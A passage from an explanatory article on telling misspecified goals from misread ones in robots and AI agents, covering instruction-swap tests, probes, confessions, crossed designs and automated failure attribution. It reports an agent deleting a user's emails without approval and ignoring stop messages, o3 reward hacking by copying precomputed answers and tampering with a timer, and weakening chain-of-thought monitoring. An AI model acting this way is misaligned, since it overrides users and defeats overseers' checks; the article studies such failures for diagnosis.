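| **The reference goal cures the failure** | The system uses its goals in this scene, and the original wording caused the trouble. The goal was misinterpreted if independent readers understood it, and misspecified if they didn't. | The system may respond only to familiar wording. Independent readers still decide whether the original goal was clear, but the reader needs attention either way. |
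| **The failure remains** | The goal has influence, but something goes wrong with the intended target. Check whether the system can reach that target at all. If it can, it misread the goal or didn't follow it. | The goal has little influence in this scene. The fault is in the system, though the original goal may have been unclear as well. |

### Reversing one constraint for a software agent

With a software agent, the investigator can change a constraint instead of a target. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a task in which an agent inspects a failed software release and plans a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version. The instruction forbids it to roll back the live system. Suppose an agent does so anyway. An investigator could rebuild the starting state in a sealed copy and try two requests that differ in a single constraint:

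- "Prepare a rollback plan and test it in staging. If the test passes, do not roll back production."
- "Prepare a rollback plan and test it in staging. If the test passes, roll back production."

The agent passes if it rolls back when told to and not otherwise. An agent that rolls back in both cases isn't using the constraint. Neither is one that never rolls back, although it would look obedient if the investigator tried only the first request.

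The staging test fails in the original task, but the investigator should make it pass here, because an agent that refused to roll back after a failed test might be showing good judgment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a pair of requests that has this problem because it tests caution as well as reading. One asks the agent to make a harmless file copy, and the other asks it to delete the user's whole working directory, which it should refuse to do without confirmation.

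It also helps to find out what the agent does when the request doesn't mention the constraint. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that language models obeyed constraints that matched their usual way of writing code more than 99% of the time, and that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. An agent that already tends to leave production alone will obey the first request whether or not it takes in the constraint, so the second request is the one that tests whether it does. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels its rules by whether they go with or against what agents do unprompted, which makes it easier to choose informative ones.

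The two requests should differ only in the feature being tested, which can be hard to arrange. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asks language models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In the version meant to remove that constraint, the user is picking up a gift card instead, which changes the whole errand. If a model's answer changes too, the investigator can't tell whether the missing constraint or the new errand caused it.

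Finally, the constraint has to reach the agent and stay in its context. During long tasks, a harness may condense the earlier conversation to save space. In the runs that *The Missing Boundary* compares, the agents took the same early steps and diverged only once the information about the constraint was gone. The log of the original request would still contain the prohibition, so the investigator should check what was in the agent's context when it acted.

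## Inspecting the reading itself

Changing the goal shows whether a system responds to it, but not which target the system derived from it. An investigator can look for that target in the system's internal state, ask the system about it, or have the system write it down before acting.

### Looking inside the network

Jiang and colleagues began with a test like those in the previous section. Each of their simulated scenes contains six grocery items, and the policies had learned to fetch one item in each scene. The researchers changed only the item's name in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Every alternative item was visible, within reach and familiar from training. They ran a similar test with two of the policies on real robots.

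| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly requested item | Went for the original item | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

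The wording of the instruction did affect these policies, even though a policy that fetches the ketchup when someone asks for milk seems from the outside to have misread or ignored the instruction. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, like "The rusty lamp is resting next to the volcano", π0.5's success at the original grocery tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. In the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, close to what a policy would get by always doing the same task.

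To see how far into the network this effect reached, they used a layerwise action readout. A policy computes its movement over many layers, and a final step, the readout, turns the last layer's numbers into a motor command. Applying the same readout to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of the movement the policy has worked out so far. The researchers compared these early estimates under a changed instruction q with those under the original one:

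D = (1/d) · ‖â_q − â_orig‖²

Here â is the estimated movement at a given layer and d is the number of values in it. With the camera images unchanged, naming something absent from the scene generally changed the estimates least, naming another visible item changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. So the instruction reached the part of the policy that computes movements. However, D measures only the size of a change, so it can't show whether the planned movement shifted toward the milk. The results also come from a single successful run per policy.

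The researchers looked for the requested item itself with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's internal numbers while leaving the network unchanged. It gives each candidate item c a score, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, and picks the item with the highest score:

ĉ = argmax_c (w_c · x + b_c)

The list x contains the internal numbers at one layer, and the probe learns the weights w_c and the constants b_c. The researchers tested such probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 60 combinations of scene and requested item in simulation and 36 from the real robot. The probes identified the requested item almost perfectly on combinations held out of training.

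This result is weaker than it sounds because the numbers in x were averages over the positions of the instruction's words, and the item's name was the only word that varied. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognizing the word "milk", whether or not the policy had connected it to the carton on the table. The probes do rule out the explanation that the name got lost inside the network, but they don't show that the policy had used the name to identify a target.

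Even a target that a probe can read may not determine what the robot does. Suppose a policy's internal state contains two numbers. The first, u, is +1 if the item usually fetched in this scene is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second, t, gives the side of the requested item in the same way. The robot goes left if 5u + t is positive and right if it is negative. A probe can read t perfectly, and changing the instruction can change the sum but never its sign, so the robot always goes to the side of the usual item.

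Jiang and colleagues found signs of such an imbalance. They estimated how much each kind of input contributed, through attention (the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on another), to the robot's movement. Instruction words accounted for 26% to 28% of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and under 2% on a benchmark for two-armed robots. A small share isn't necessarily a fault, since one word can be enough to pick a target. But in one example, where the instruction had changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the item's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it.

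Fine-tuning may have contributed to the failure. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal states clustered by requested item, but afterwards the states in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that any of these patterns causes the failure.

### Strengthening the signal

Testing whether an internal state causes a robot's behavior requires changing that state and seeing whether the robot behaves differently. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Linear Decodability* with policies that predict both how the scene will change and how to move.

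The researchers first placed probes on the internal states attached to small patches of the camera image. Each probe had to distinguish patches showing the requested object from patches showing another candidate, which it couldn't do from the object's name alone. In a policy that seldom followed changed instructions, the probes' accuracy averaged 51.5% across layers, compared with 50% for guessing. After further training on scenes that each came with several instructions, the policy's success rate in new scenes rose from 11.1% to 47.8%, and the probes' average accuracy rose to 77.5%.

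The first figure makes it look as if the original policy had barely connected words with objects. But a signal too faint for most probes can still point to the right object. Ji, Chen and colleagues isolated it by giving two instructions in the same scene. Let Δ_A be the difference between the states at object A and at object B when the instruction asks for A, and let Δ_B be the same difference when it asks for B. Then:

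I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

U = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2

I is the part that reverses with the instruction. U is the part that stays the same, including what the objects look like and the policy's tendency to go for one of them. In one layer of the OpenWAM policy, the average U had a length of 26.1 and the average I had a length of only 3.4.

The researchers then added 32 times I to the patches that showed the requested object. Without retraining, OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and it reached the right object in 80% of runs instead of 7%. Shifting the habit signal from the usual object to the requested one worked about as well, raising success to 50.8%. This supports their view that the two signals compete and that the habit signal normally overrides the other.

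The researchers marked where the requested object was, so the policy didn't find it unaided, but the signal they amplified came from the policy's own response to the instruction. Much of OpenWAM's apparent misreading was therefore probably a failure to follow a goal it had read. The same may be true of the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, but probes on the instruction's words can't show whether it is.

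Investigators who use probes should therefore apply them to the states that represent the objects as well as those that represent the words. A probe can detect information that the system doesn't use or miss information that is present. Amplifying the signal and running the system again is more informative, but it requires access to the network's internals, which users of commercial software agents rarely have.

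### Asking the agent afterwards

Anyone can question a software agent, but its answers should be treated with caution. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued despite three messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

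According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without her approval. The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

According to Yue, the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the earlier conversation to fit the model's working memory, and her rule was lost. If so, the model no longer had the rule when it began deleting. Its reply that it remembered the rule reads as an admission that it had read the goal and not followed it, but the model could have generated that reply without the original instruction, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

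The reply is weak evidence because the agent would probably have said yes whether or not it still had the rule. Suppose an agent that still had the rule would say yes 95% of the time, and one that had lost it would say yes 90% of the time. If an investigator thought both equally likely beforehand, a yes should raise their estimate of the probability that the agent still had the rule from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

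Yue's explanation isn't certain either, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it only as her account. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed something. The loss of the original rule also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. An investigator would have to check whether her stop messages reached the model while it was running commands.

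The condensed conversation would be better evidence than the confession, since it would show whether condensing had removed the rule. An investigator could also restore a copy of the session from just before the first deletion and ask the agent what it had permission to do, without mentioning the rule.

### Written reasoning and explanations

There are general reasons to distrust a model's explanation of itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model produces its explanations by the same process as its other answers, with no separate access to how it reached a decision. It may also produce the explanation the user seems to want. Asking for the explanation before the model decides doesn't fully solve these problems, because the request can change the decision.

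Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence of how they interpreted a goal because it dates from the time of the decision, but it is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 open-weight models. Both the reasoning and the answer mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Reading the reasoning would therefore have revealed the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about a third for the answers alone. The study searched for keywords, so it may have counted cases where the model mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence.

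Reasoning can also mention the right things without determining the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests for this by altering a step in an agent's reasoning and checking whether the final answer changes. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans aren't changing the climate, and it still reached almost the same answer. *Project Ariadne* concludes that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. But the agent may have noticed the false premise and corrected it, in which case its ordinary reasoning may affect its answers more than this test suggests.

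Explanations carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), AI models tried to predict another model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best-performing models, corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An investigator can therefore use an explanation to form a hypothesis about how the system read the goal, then test that hypothesis by changing the goal and running the system again.

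A model's full reasoning isn't always available. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI showed customers only summaries as of May 2026, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehavior than watching its actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could undermine this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are already weakening.

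### Models that disown what they did

Sometimes a model states that its own conduct was not what the user wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and it tampered with the timer so that the program appeared extremely fast. METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no in ten out of ten attempts.

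o3 seems to have understood the goal but not followed it. On another task, METR tried adding a sentence to the instructions, such as one telling the model not to cheat. This made almost no difference, so unclear wording was probably not the problem there. But when o3 answered the question about the user's intention, it was assessing a finished plan. Its answer shows that it could recognize the mismatch when someone pointed to it, but not whether it had done so while planning.

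A model's reasoning from the time of the act helps show how it read the goal. METR built an automated classifier, OpenAI ran it on o3's reasoning in 2,752 past queries, and METR then reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand. In those cases, o3 had discussed the exploits in its reasoning, in terms very similar to its later descriptions of them.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted, which fits a misinterpreted goal better. On another task, the instructions allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule to get a higher score or had forgotten it, the same uncertainty as in Yue's case.

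A model may also read an instruction correctly but be unable to carry it out. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models often wrote in that reasoning that they weren't complying, but still failed to comply.

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its failures (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The model answers normally and then, on request, writes a separate confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes anything that was unclear. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

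In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model correctly listed the requirement and admitted that the letter didn't meet it. It had therefore read the goal correctly but failed to carry it out.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all answers, not 4.4% of failures. If it had broken its instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, 22% of its failures would have gone unconfessed (0.044 / 0.20).

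Nearly all the missed failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This limits what an investigator can learn from confessions. A model that understood the goal and did something else can admit it, but one that misread the goal will usually report that it complied. In that case, the list of instructions at the start of the confession is more useful, because a person can compare it with what they meant. The request for a confession is also general, so it doesn't give away the answer as Yue's question did.

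### Getting the reading in writing first

A person can make the same comparison before the system acts. Yue tried to do this by asking the agent for a list of what it would delete. Her mistake was relying on the agent to retain her rule. A separate program that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have worked even after the agent lost the rule.

A system's stated reading has to be more specific than the original goal. If a user asks an agent to "delete the old files" and it replies "I will delete the old files", the user learns nothing about how it interpreted "old". A list of the files it plans to delete would reveal that the only backup was among them. A robot could state its reading formally, such as "inside(milk, basket)", which a program can check against the result, or it could generate a goal image.

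These translations can introduce their own errors. An image editor may draw the wrong object, and an automated evaluator like Chatterjee and colleagues' sometimes disagrees with human judgments. A person who checks the picture before the robot moves can catch some of the remaining errors if the picture shows everything that matters.

The command a software agent proposes shows explicitly how it interpreted the request. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent proposes a command that would send him money. The paper's checking program is meant to stop such a command before it runs. Its reason for stopping a command also helps locate the fault. A wrong tool or an unsupported value suggests that the agent is at fault, while a choice between equally supported actions suggests that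 the request was underspecified.

The paper tested this check with 11 language models on two benchmarks. On average, the check misclassified 2.1% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark and 18.7% in the other. When the models only judged whether an action was acceptable, the error rates were 44.3% and 32.4%.

How useful such a check is depends on how often agents go wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 runs are misaligned, and the check misses 18.7% of them. Suppose it also stops 13% of the other runs, the share of successful runs it stopped on the same benchmark. It would then stop about 41 misaligned runs and 124 others. Only about one stop in four would prevent a misaligned action, although some of the others would catch requests that really were unclear.

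A written reading is good evidence only if the system acts on it. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a robot design that makes this condition precise. It turns the instruction L into a separate representation of the intent, G, and the controller chooses the next action A from G and the current observation O. The question is how much the original instruction would still reveal about the action:

ε = I(L; A | G, O)

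If ε is zero, G contains everything in the instruction that matters for the next action. The design assumes ε is close to zero. A person also has to be able to understand G, which may be just a list of numbers.

A language model that restates its task usually still has the original request in its context, so it can act on the request and ignore the restatement. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plan may be only a plausible justification rather than the cause of its actions. An investigator can test this by editing the restatement. Suppose a user asks a robot for the blue block and the system correctly writes "blue". The investigator changes that word to "red", leaves the original request alone and lets the system continue. If the robot goes for the red block, the restatement controls its choice, and checking the restatement in advance is worthwhile. If the robot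 still goes for the blue block, its target comes from somewhere else, and approving the restatement offers little protection.

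## Dividing the blame when both sides are at fault

When a person gives a robot a poor goal and the robot also reads goals badly, correcting the goal prevents some failures, and so does replacing the reader. To find out how much each fault contributes to the failure rate, an investigator can use a crossed design, testing a good and a poor goal with both a good and a poor reader and measuring the success rate of all four combinations.

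Chatterjee and colleagues published the numbers for such a design, although they were comparing image editors and not assigning blame. They worked with CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with colored blocks and 34 kinds of task, and ran two existing robot policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, on the same 1,087 test cases without training either any further. The good goal was a picture of the true end state. The poor goal here is the picture that Gemini 3 Pro Image, a commercial editor, drew for the same task. These are the success rates on one-step tasks:

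| Goal image | GHIL-Glue (weaker policy) | GR-MG (stronger policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's picture | 13.2% | 63.3% |
| True end state | 39.0% | 73.6% |

Replacing both the picture and the policy raises success from 13.2% to 73.6%, a gain of 60.4 points. How much of that gain comes from the picture depends on the order of repair:

- If the picture comes first, it adds 25.8 points (13.2% to 39.0%), and the policy then adds 34.6.
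- If the policy comes first, it adds 50.1 points (13.2% to 63.3%), and the picture then adds only 10.3.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two repairs overlap. Separately they add 25.8 and 50.1 points, a total of 75.9, but together they add only 60.4. If a repair never spoils a task that would have succeeded anyway, at least 15.5% of tasks could have been rescued by either repair alone. Whichever repair comes first gets the credit for those tasks. The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.7 points if the four sets of runs are independent.

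A common way to settle on one figure is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, which averages each side's contribution over all possible orders:

Goal's share = ½ · [(39.0 − 13.2) + (73.6 − 63.3)] ≈ 18 points

Policy's share = ½ · [(63.3 − 13.2) + (73.6 − 39.0)] ≈ 42 points

With two sides, this amounts to dividing the overlap equally, though the data don't require an equal division. If the manufacturer had promised that its robot could cope with imperfect pictures, it would be reasonable to assign the whole overlap to the policy, which gives 10.3 points for the goal and 50.1 for the policy. If the person had promised accurate pictures, it would be reasonable to assign it to the goal instead, which gives 25.8 for the goal and 34.6 for the policy. The average assumes that neither side had to get things right first, and whether that is true is partly a question about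 responsibility.

Someone who can make only one repair needs the gain from that repair, not the average. With true images, the weaker policy gains 25.8 points and the stronger one gains 10.3.

### What the two shares contain

The goal's share depends on how poor the poor goal is. Repeating the calculation with other editors gives very different answers for the goal and nearly the same answer for the policy:

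| Source of the poor image | Success with GHIL-Glue | Success with GR-MG | Goal's averaged share | Policy's averaged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal | 29.2% | 73.1% | 5 points | 39 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 13.2% | 63.3% | 18 points | 42 points |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 8.0% | 60.2% | 22 points | 43 points |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 2.6% | 50.3% | 30 points | 41 points |

SGE-Goal is Chatterjee and colleagues' own editor. Existing vision models first mark where the object is. Versions of the open model FLUX.1 Kontext, which the team trained for this purpose, then mark where the object should end up and draw the picture. The 18 points are therefore not a general measure of how much bad goals matter to these robots.

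The editor also only stands in for a human who chose a poor image. A person might pick an outdated photo or nudge a neighboring object while setting up the scene, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people make these mistakes. If the editor is part of the system, the human's goal was the written instruction, and the 18 points count against the system.

Even if the image editor that generates the goal is outside the system, some of the blame assigned to the goal may belong to the policy that interprets it. In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) point out that small flaws in a generated image, such as a contrast shift or blur, can throw off a policy trained only on real camera images. They tried to make their policy tolerate such flaws by applying different random crops and color changes to the current scene and the goal image during training.

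Chatterjee and colleagues' automated evaluator scored Gemini and SGE-Goal almost equally on changing the right object (35.0% and 36.1% of pictures) and showing the right final state (45.9% and 46.1%). Yet GHIL-Glue succeeded more than twice as often with SGE-Goal's pictures. The difference probably comes from changes elsewhere in the image, many of which a person would ignore. When a failure comes from changes a person would ignore, the goal wasn't misspecified, even if a cleaner picture would have prevented the failure.

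The policy's share of the blame combines even more factors. Replacing GHIL-Glue with GR-MG changes both how the system interprets the goal and how skillfully it moves, and the success rates don't separate the two. It also changes how well the test suits the policy. Hatch and colleagues built GHIL-Glue's controller to reach a series of nearby subgoals, but this experiment gave it a single picture of the end of each step. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat their results as a relative comparison between editors.

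The stronger policy, described in *GR-MG* (2024), acts on a written instruction as well as a goal image, which further complicates dividing the blame. When Gemini drew a poor picture, GR-MG still had a correct instruction, and with the instruction alone it succeeds in 59.0% of tasks. Adding FLUX.1 Kontext's pictures lowered that to 50.3%. So part of the apparent benefit of a better policy comes from having a second, correct goal.

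A third policy shows how much a second goal can matter. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Octo, to act on either a picture or a sentence, and then tested it with the picture alone and with both:

| Goal image | Picture alone | Picture and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's picture | 21.0% | 45.6% |
| True end state | 36.2% | 50.1% |

A correct picture added 15.2 points to Octo's score without the sentence, but only 4.5 points with it. An investigator who tests pictures only when Octo also has the sentence could easily conclude that the pictures hardly matter.

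The bottom row also helps to separate misreading from lack of skill. The same network made the movements in both columns, so its skill didn't change, but adding the sentence raised success by 13.9 points. In at least that share of tasks, Octo could do what the picture showed but didn't do it from the picture alone. If a competent reader would have understood those pictures, these are failures to read or follow the goal.

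A more direct method is to record which object the robot goes for, as Fang and colleagues did, and score the choice of target separately from the movement. If the investigator can also repair these two separately, the average covers the six possible orders of repairing the goal, the choice of target and the movement.

### From failure rates to a single failure

The crossed design tests whether correcting only the goal would have prevented a given failure, whether correcting only the reader would have, and whether both corrections were needed.

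When the robot doesn't know the word "azure", either saying "blue" or teaching it the word would prevent the failure. Now suppose that someone who wants the blue block says "the red block" by mistake, to a robot that takes the red block whatever anyone asks for. Preventing this failure requires both correcting the instruction and fixing the robot. If only the instruction were corrected, the robot would still take the red block, and if only the robot were fixed, it would take the red block because it was told to.

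The Shapley value splits the blame equally in both cases, even though either side alone could have prevented the failure with "azure" and neither alone could have prevented the one with the slip. An investigator should therefore report the result of every combination along with the split.

The "azure" case also shows that the crossed design measures what would have prevented a failure, not who was at fault. Half of the blame falls on the person who said "azure" only because a different word would have helped, even though they did nothing wrong by the reasonable-reader standard. The investigator still needs a standard to decide who should have prevented the failure.

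### Sorting failed runs by cause

Running every combination requires a lot of compute when an agent has taken dozens of steps. In a post-mortem, someone usually reads the log and names a cause, and developers increasingly give that job to a language model.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, tested how well this works. They collected 170 failed runs from 11 task settings, including customer service, cloud computing incidents and web research. Annotators marked every misstep in a run, then picked out the critical failure, the first one from which the run never recovered, and assigned it one of nine causes. The work took 62.5 hours.

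In Barke and colleagues' sample of 30 runs, three annotators agreed closely on the causes, with a mean chance-corrected score of 0.89. Tang and colleagues' experts agreed far less often about coding agents. One reason may be that Barke and colleagues developed their categories from the same three settings as the sample, so the categories were likely to fit.

The most useful runs for telling bad requests from misread ones come from τ-bench, a simulated retail service. One language model plays a customer, and another acts as the agent, which can cancel orders, exchange items and so on. The agent failed 39 of 115 tasks. Barke and colleagues then had GPT-5 judge each failed run three times, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each possible cause of failure. In a second version, the judge also received a list of rule violations. Their program produces this list by turning the shop's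 policy and the agent's tool descriptions into specific rules, then checking each step of the run against them.

| Cause according to the annotators | Failed runs | Judge's accuracy with checklist | Judge's accuracy with checklist and violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified intent | 13 (33.3%) | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction or plan not followed | 8 (20.5%) | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Tool output misinterpreted | 8 (20.5%) | 66.7% | 100% |
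| Misaligned plan | 6 (15.4%) | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Request not supported by any tool | 2 (5.1%) | 0% | 0% |
| Invented information | 1 (2.6%) | 0% | 0% |
| System failure | 1 (2.6%) | 0% | 66.7% |

The list of violations made the judge much more accurate on misaligned plans. The judge assessed six such runs three times each, and its correct answers rose from 1 of 18 without the list to 11 of 18 with it. The list made no difference for underspecified intent, where the judge was wrong all 39 times both with and without it. This may be because the list mostly contains things the agent did wrong. If a customer leaves out a necessary detail, the agent may not clearly break a rule at any step.

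Suppose a company used this judge to label its failed runs and then counted the labels. According to the annotators, a third of these failures began with an incomplete request, but the judge would have attributed every one of those to something else. It would probably have blamed the agent for many of them, since Barke and colleagues note that it used "instruction or plan not followed" as a catch-all when it had only the checklist. The company might then spend money retraining the agent when it should have changed the order form.

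The company couldn't correct the total afterwards either. If a judge reliably catches half of the underspecified requests and never raises a false alarm, doubling its count gives a fair estimate, but if it catches none, its count can't be used to estimate the total.

These accuracy figures cover only 39 runs and one judge model, and a different judge might do better. But a company should test its own judge on failures that people have already sorted by cause, and measure accuracy on each cause separately, because overall accuracy can improve a good deal while accuracy on one cause stays at zero. Until the judge passes such a test, it makes sense to have independent readers check the requests as well.

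Automated judges can also mistake a late symptom for the cause. In one web research run, the agent in charge treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and planned around it. Much later, a safety filter blocked a step, and the judge attributed the failure to the filter.

### What a single label hides

The definitions don't support reading the table as a division of blame, with 33.3% of failures due to the customer's goal and 15.4% due to the agent's reading of it.

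Barke and colleagues define a misaligned plan in two ways, only one of which involves a misinterpreted goal. In their list of causes, the agent "misinterprets the user's goal or constraints" and so makes a wrong plan. But where they explain how to tell this category from a failure to follow instructions, the agent understands the user's intent correctly but still forms the wrong plan.

Their own example fits the second description better. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The assistant knew this but wrongly believed that the shop's policy let it cancel a single item, and it canceled the whole order. So the 15.4% includes at least one failure that wasn't a misreading, and the true share of misread goals in that category could be much lower.

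"Underspecified intent" is also a broad label. One question on the checklist is whether the agent went ahead without missing information or failed to ask for it when needed. The label can therefore cover both a request with a gap that any competent agent would have asked about and a request that no agent could have completed. Under the evidence standard, the agent may share the fault in the first case.

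Requiring exactly one label per critical failure causes a different problem. In one run, the task called for a black lamp without specifying which type, and the shop had several. Three steps later, the assistant changed the customer's order before the customer had finished choosing. This locked the order, so the customer could not also change a backpack.

The annotators recorded both errors. They attributed the lamp error to the customer, as underspecified intent, and the locked order to the assistant, as a misaligned plan. But the totals count the run only as underspecified intent and omit the assistant's error, because the lamp error came first and the run never recovered from it.

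The run would probably have failed even if the customer had specified the lamp, because the assistant would still have locked the order before the customer got to the backpack. An assistant that waited would have fixed the backpack, but it could still have picked the wrong lamp. Asking which type of lamp to order might not have helped, since the model playing the customer had no instruction about the type either. Both sides needed fixing, as in the case of the slip of the tongue in front of the robot that always takes the red block. A label that blames only the customer is misleading, even though the annotators followed their rule correctly.

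An investigator can avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each side that records whether it fell short of the agreed standard and whether correcting its error alone would have changed the outcome. In the black lamp case, both sides made an error, and correcting only one would not have changed the outcome.

### Other work on automated failure attribution

Most other research in this area tries to find where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set the pattern with the Who&When benchmark, in which a judge reads the log of several cooperating agents and names one responsible agent and one decisive step. This format makes it hard for the judge to answer that the request was at fault.

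The task is hard for judges. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on the benchmark's 184 runs. Its own method, which traces how later steps used the results of earlier ones, did best and found the exact step in up to 52.7% of runs. The AGENTRX method found it in 36% to 40%, depending on the underlying model. In the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps, the best method found it only 17.2% of the time.

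Scores were higher on 300 text-based runs from a newer benchmark, whose creators deliberately injected the errors. The best method found the exact step where the error occurred in 80.3% of runs, but named the right type of error in only 41.0%. With two other underlying models, it named the right type in 34.0% and 37.7%. Telling a misspecified goal from a misinterpreted one requires identifying the type of error, so a judge that is good at finding the step may still be of little help.

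Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked five recent commercial models to find the failing step, and the models were right in 43% to 52% of shorter runs and 25% to 39% of longer ones. The study also found that the internal states of small open models contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. One model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14.3% of the shorter runs, whereas a linear probe on its internal states found it in 47.6%. However, the probe had trained on runs with known answers, so it may partly have learned what kind of step annotators tend to choose.

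Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from the answer key. According to *DoVer* (2025), the annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%. *DoVer* points out that an agent often makes several attempts within one run, and one run in the benchmark contains four. Since each attempt can fail for a different reason, there may be no single decisive step. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators initially worked independently, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

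Disagreement was greater still when annotators could flag as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 runs to three experts and deliberately didn't tell them what a correct run looks like. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, only 16.2% were flagged by all three, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept their writing code first.

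The paper concludes that a failure can have several valid attributions, and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one. Some of the lone flags may be mistakes, but others probably reflect different standards, as with disagreements over requests. By contrast, Barke and colleagues' annotators, whose agreement was 0.89, shared a set of definitions and had to choose one cause from a short list, which makes agreement much easier. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules may still lump together things that an investigator needs to separate.

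*DoVer* tests its explanations of a failure by changing the run and replaying it, which gives evidence that depends less on anyone's idea of the right strategy. But such a test must allow for more than one error. Deng and colleagues, for example, define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. By that definition, the black lamp run may have no decisive error.

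The investigator could use a crossed design, replaying the run several times in each of four versions: as it happened, with the lamp specified, with an assistant that waits for the customer to finish choosing, and with both changes. If only the last version reliably succeeds, both sides were at fault.

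## Who is responsible

A crossed design can show that either of two repairs would have prevented a failure, but not which side should have made the repair. Responsibility depends on what each side had promised, what it could have foreseen and what it could reasonably have done to prevent the failure.

The three parties that matter most are the user who supplies the goal, the business that deploys the system, and the developer who trains the reader and designs the input. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government agency and a group of more than 20 lawyers, adds firms that supply tools, platforms and finished applications, and third parties the system may harm. One firm can have several of these roles.

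| Party | What it controls | How it can be at fault when a goal goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | The words or picture, the context, any approvals | Names the wrong target, or leaves out something the system had no way to know |
| Deployer | The tasks the system gets, its permissions, the points where a human must approve | Gives the system access that the task doesn't need |
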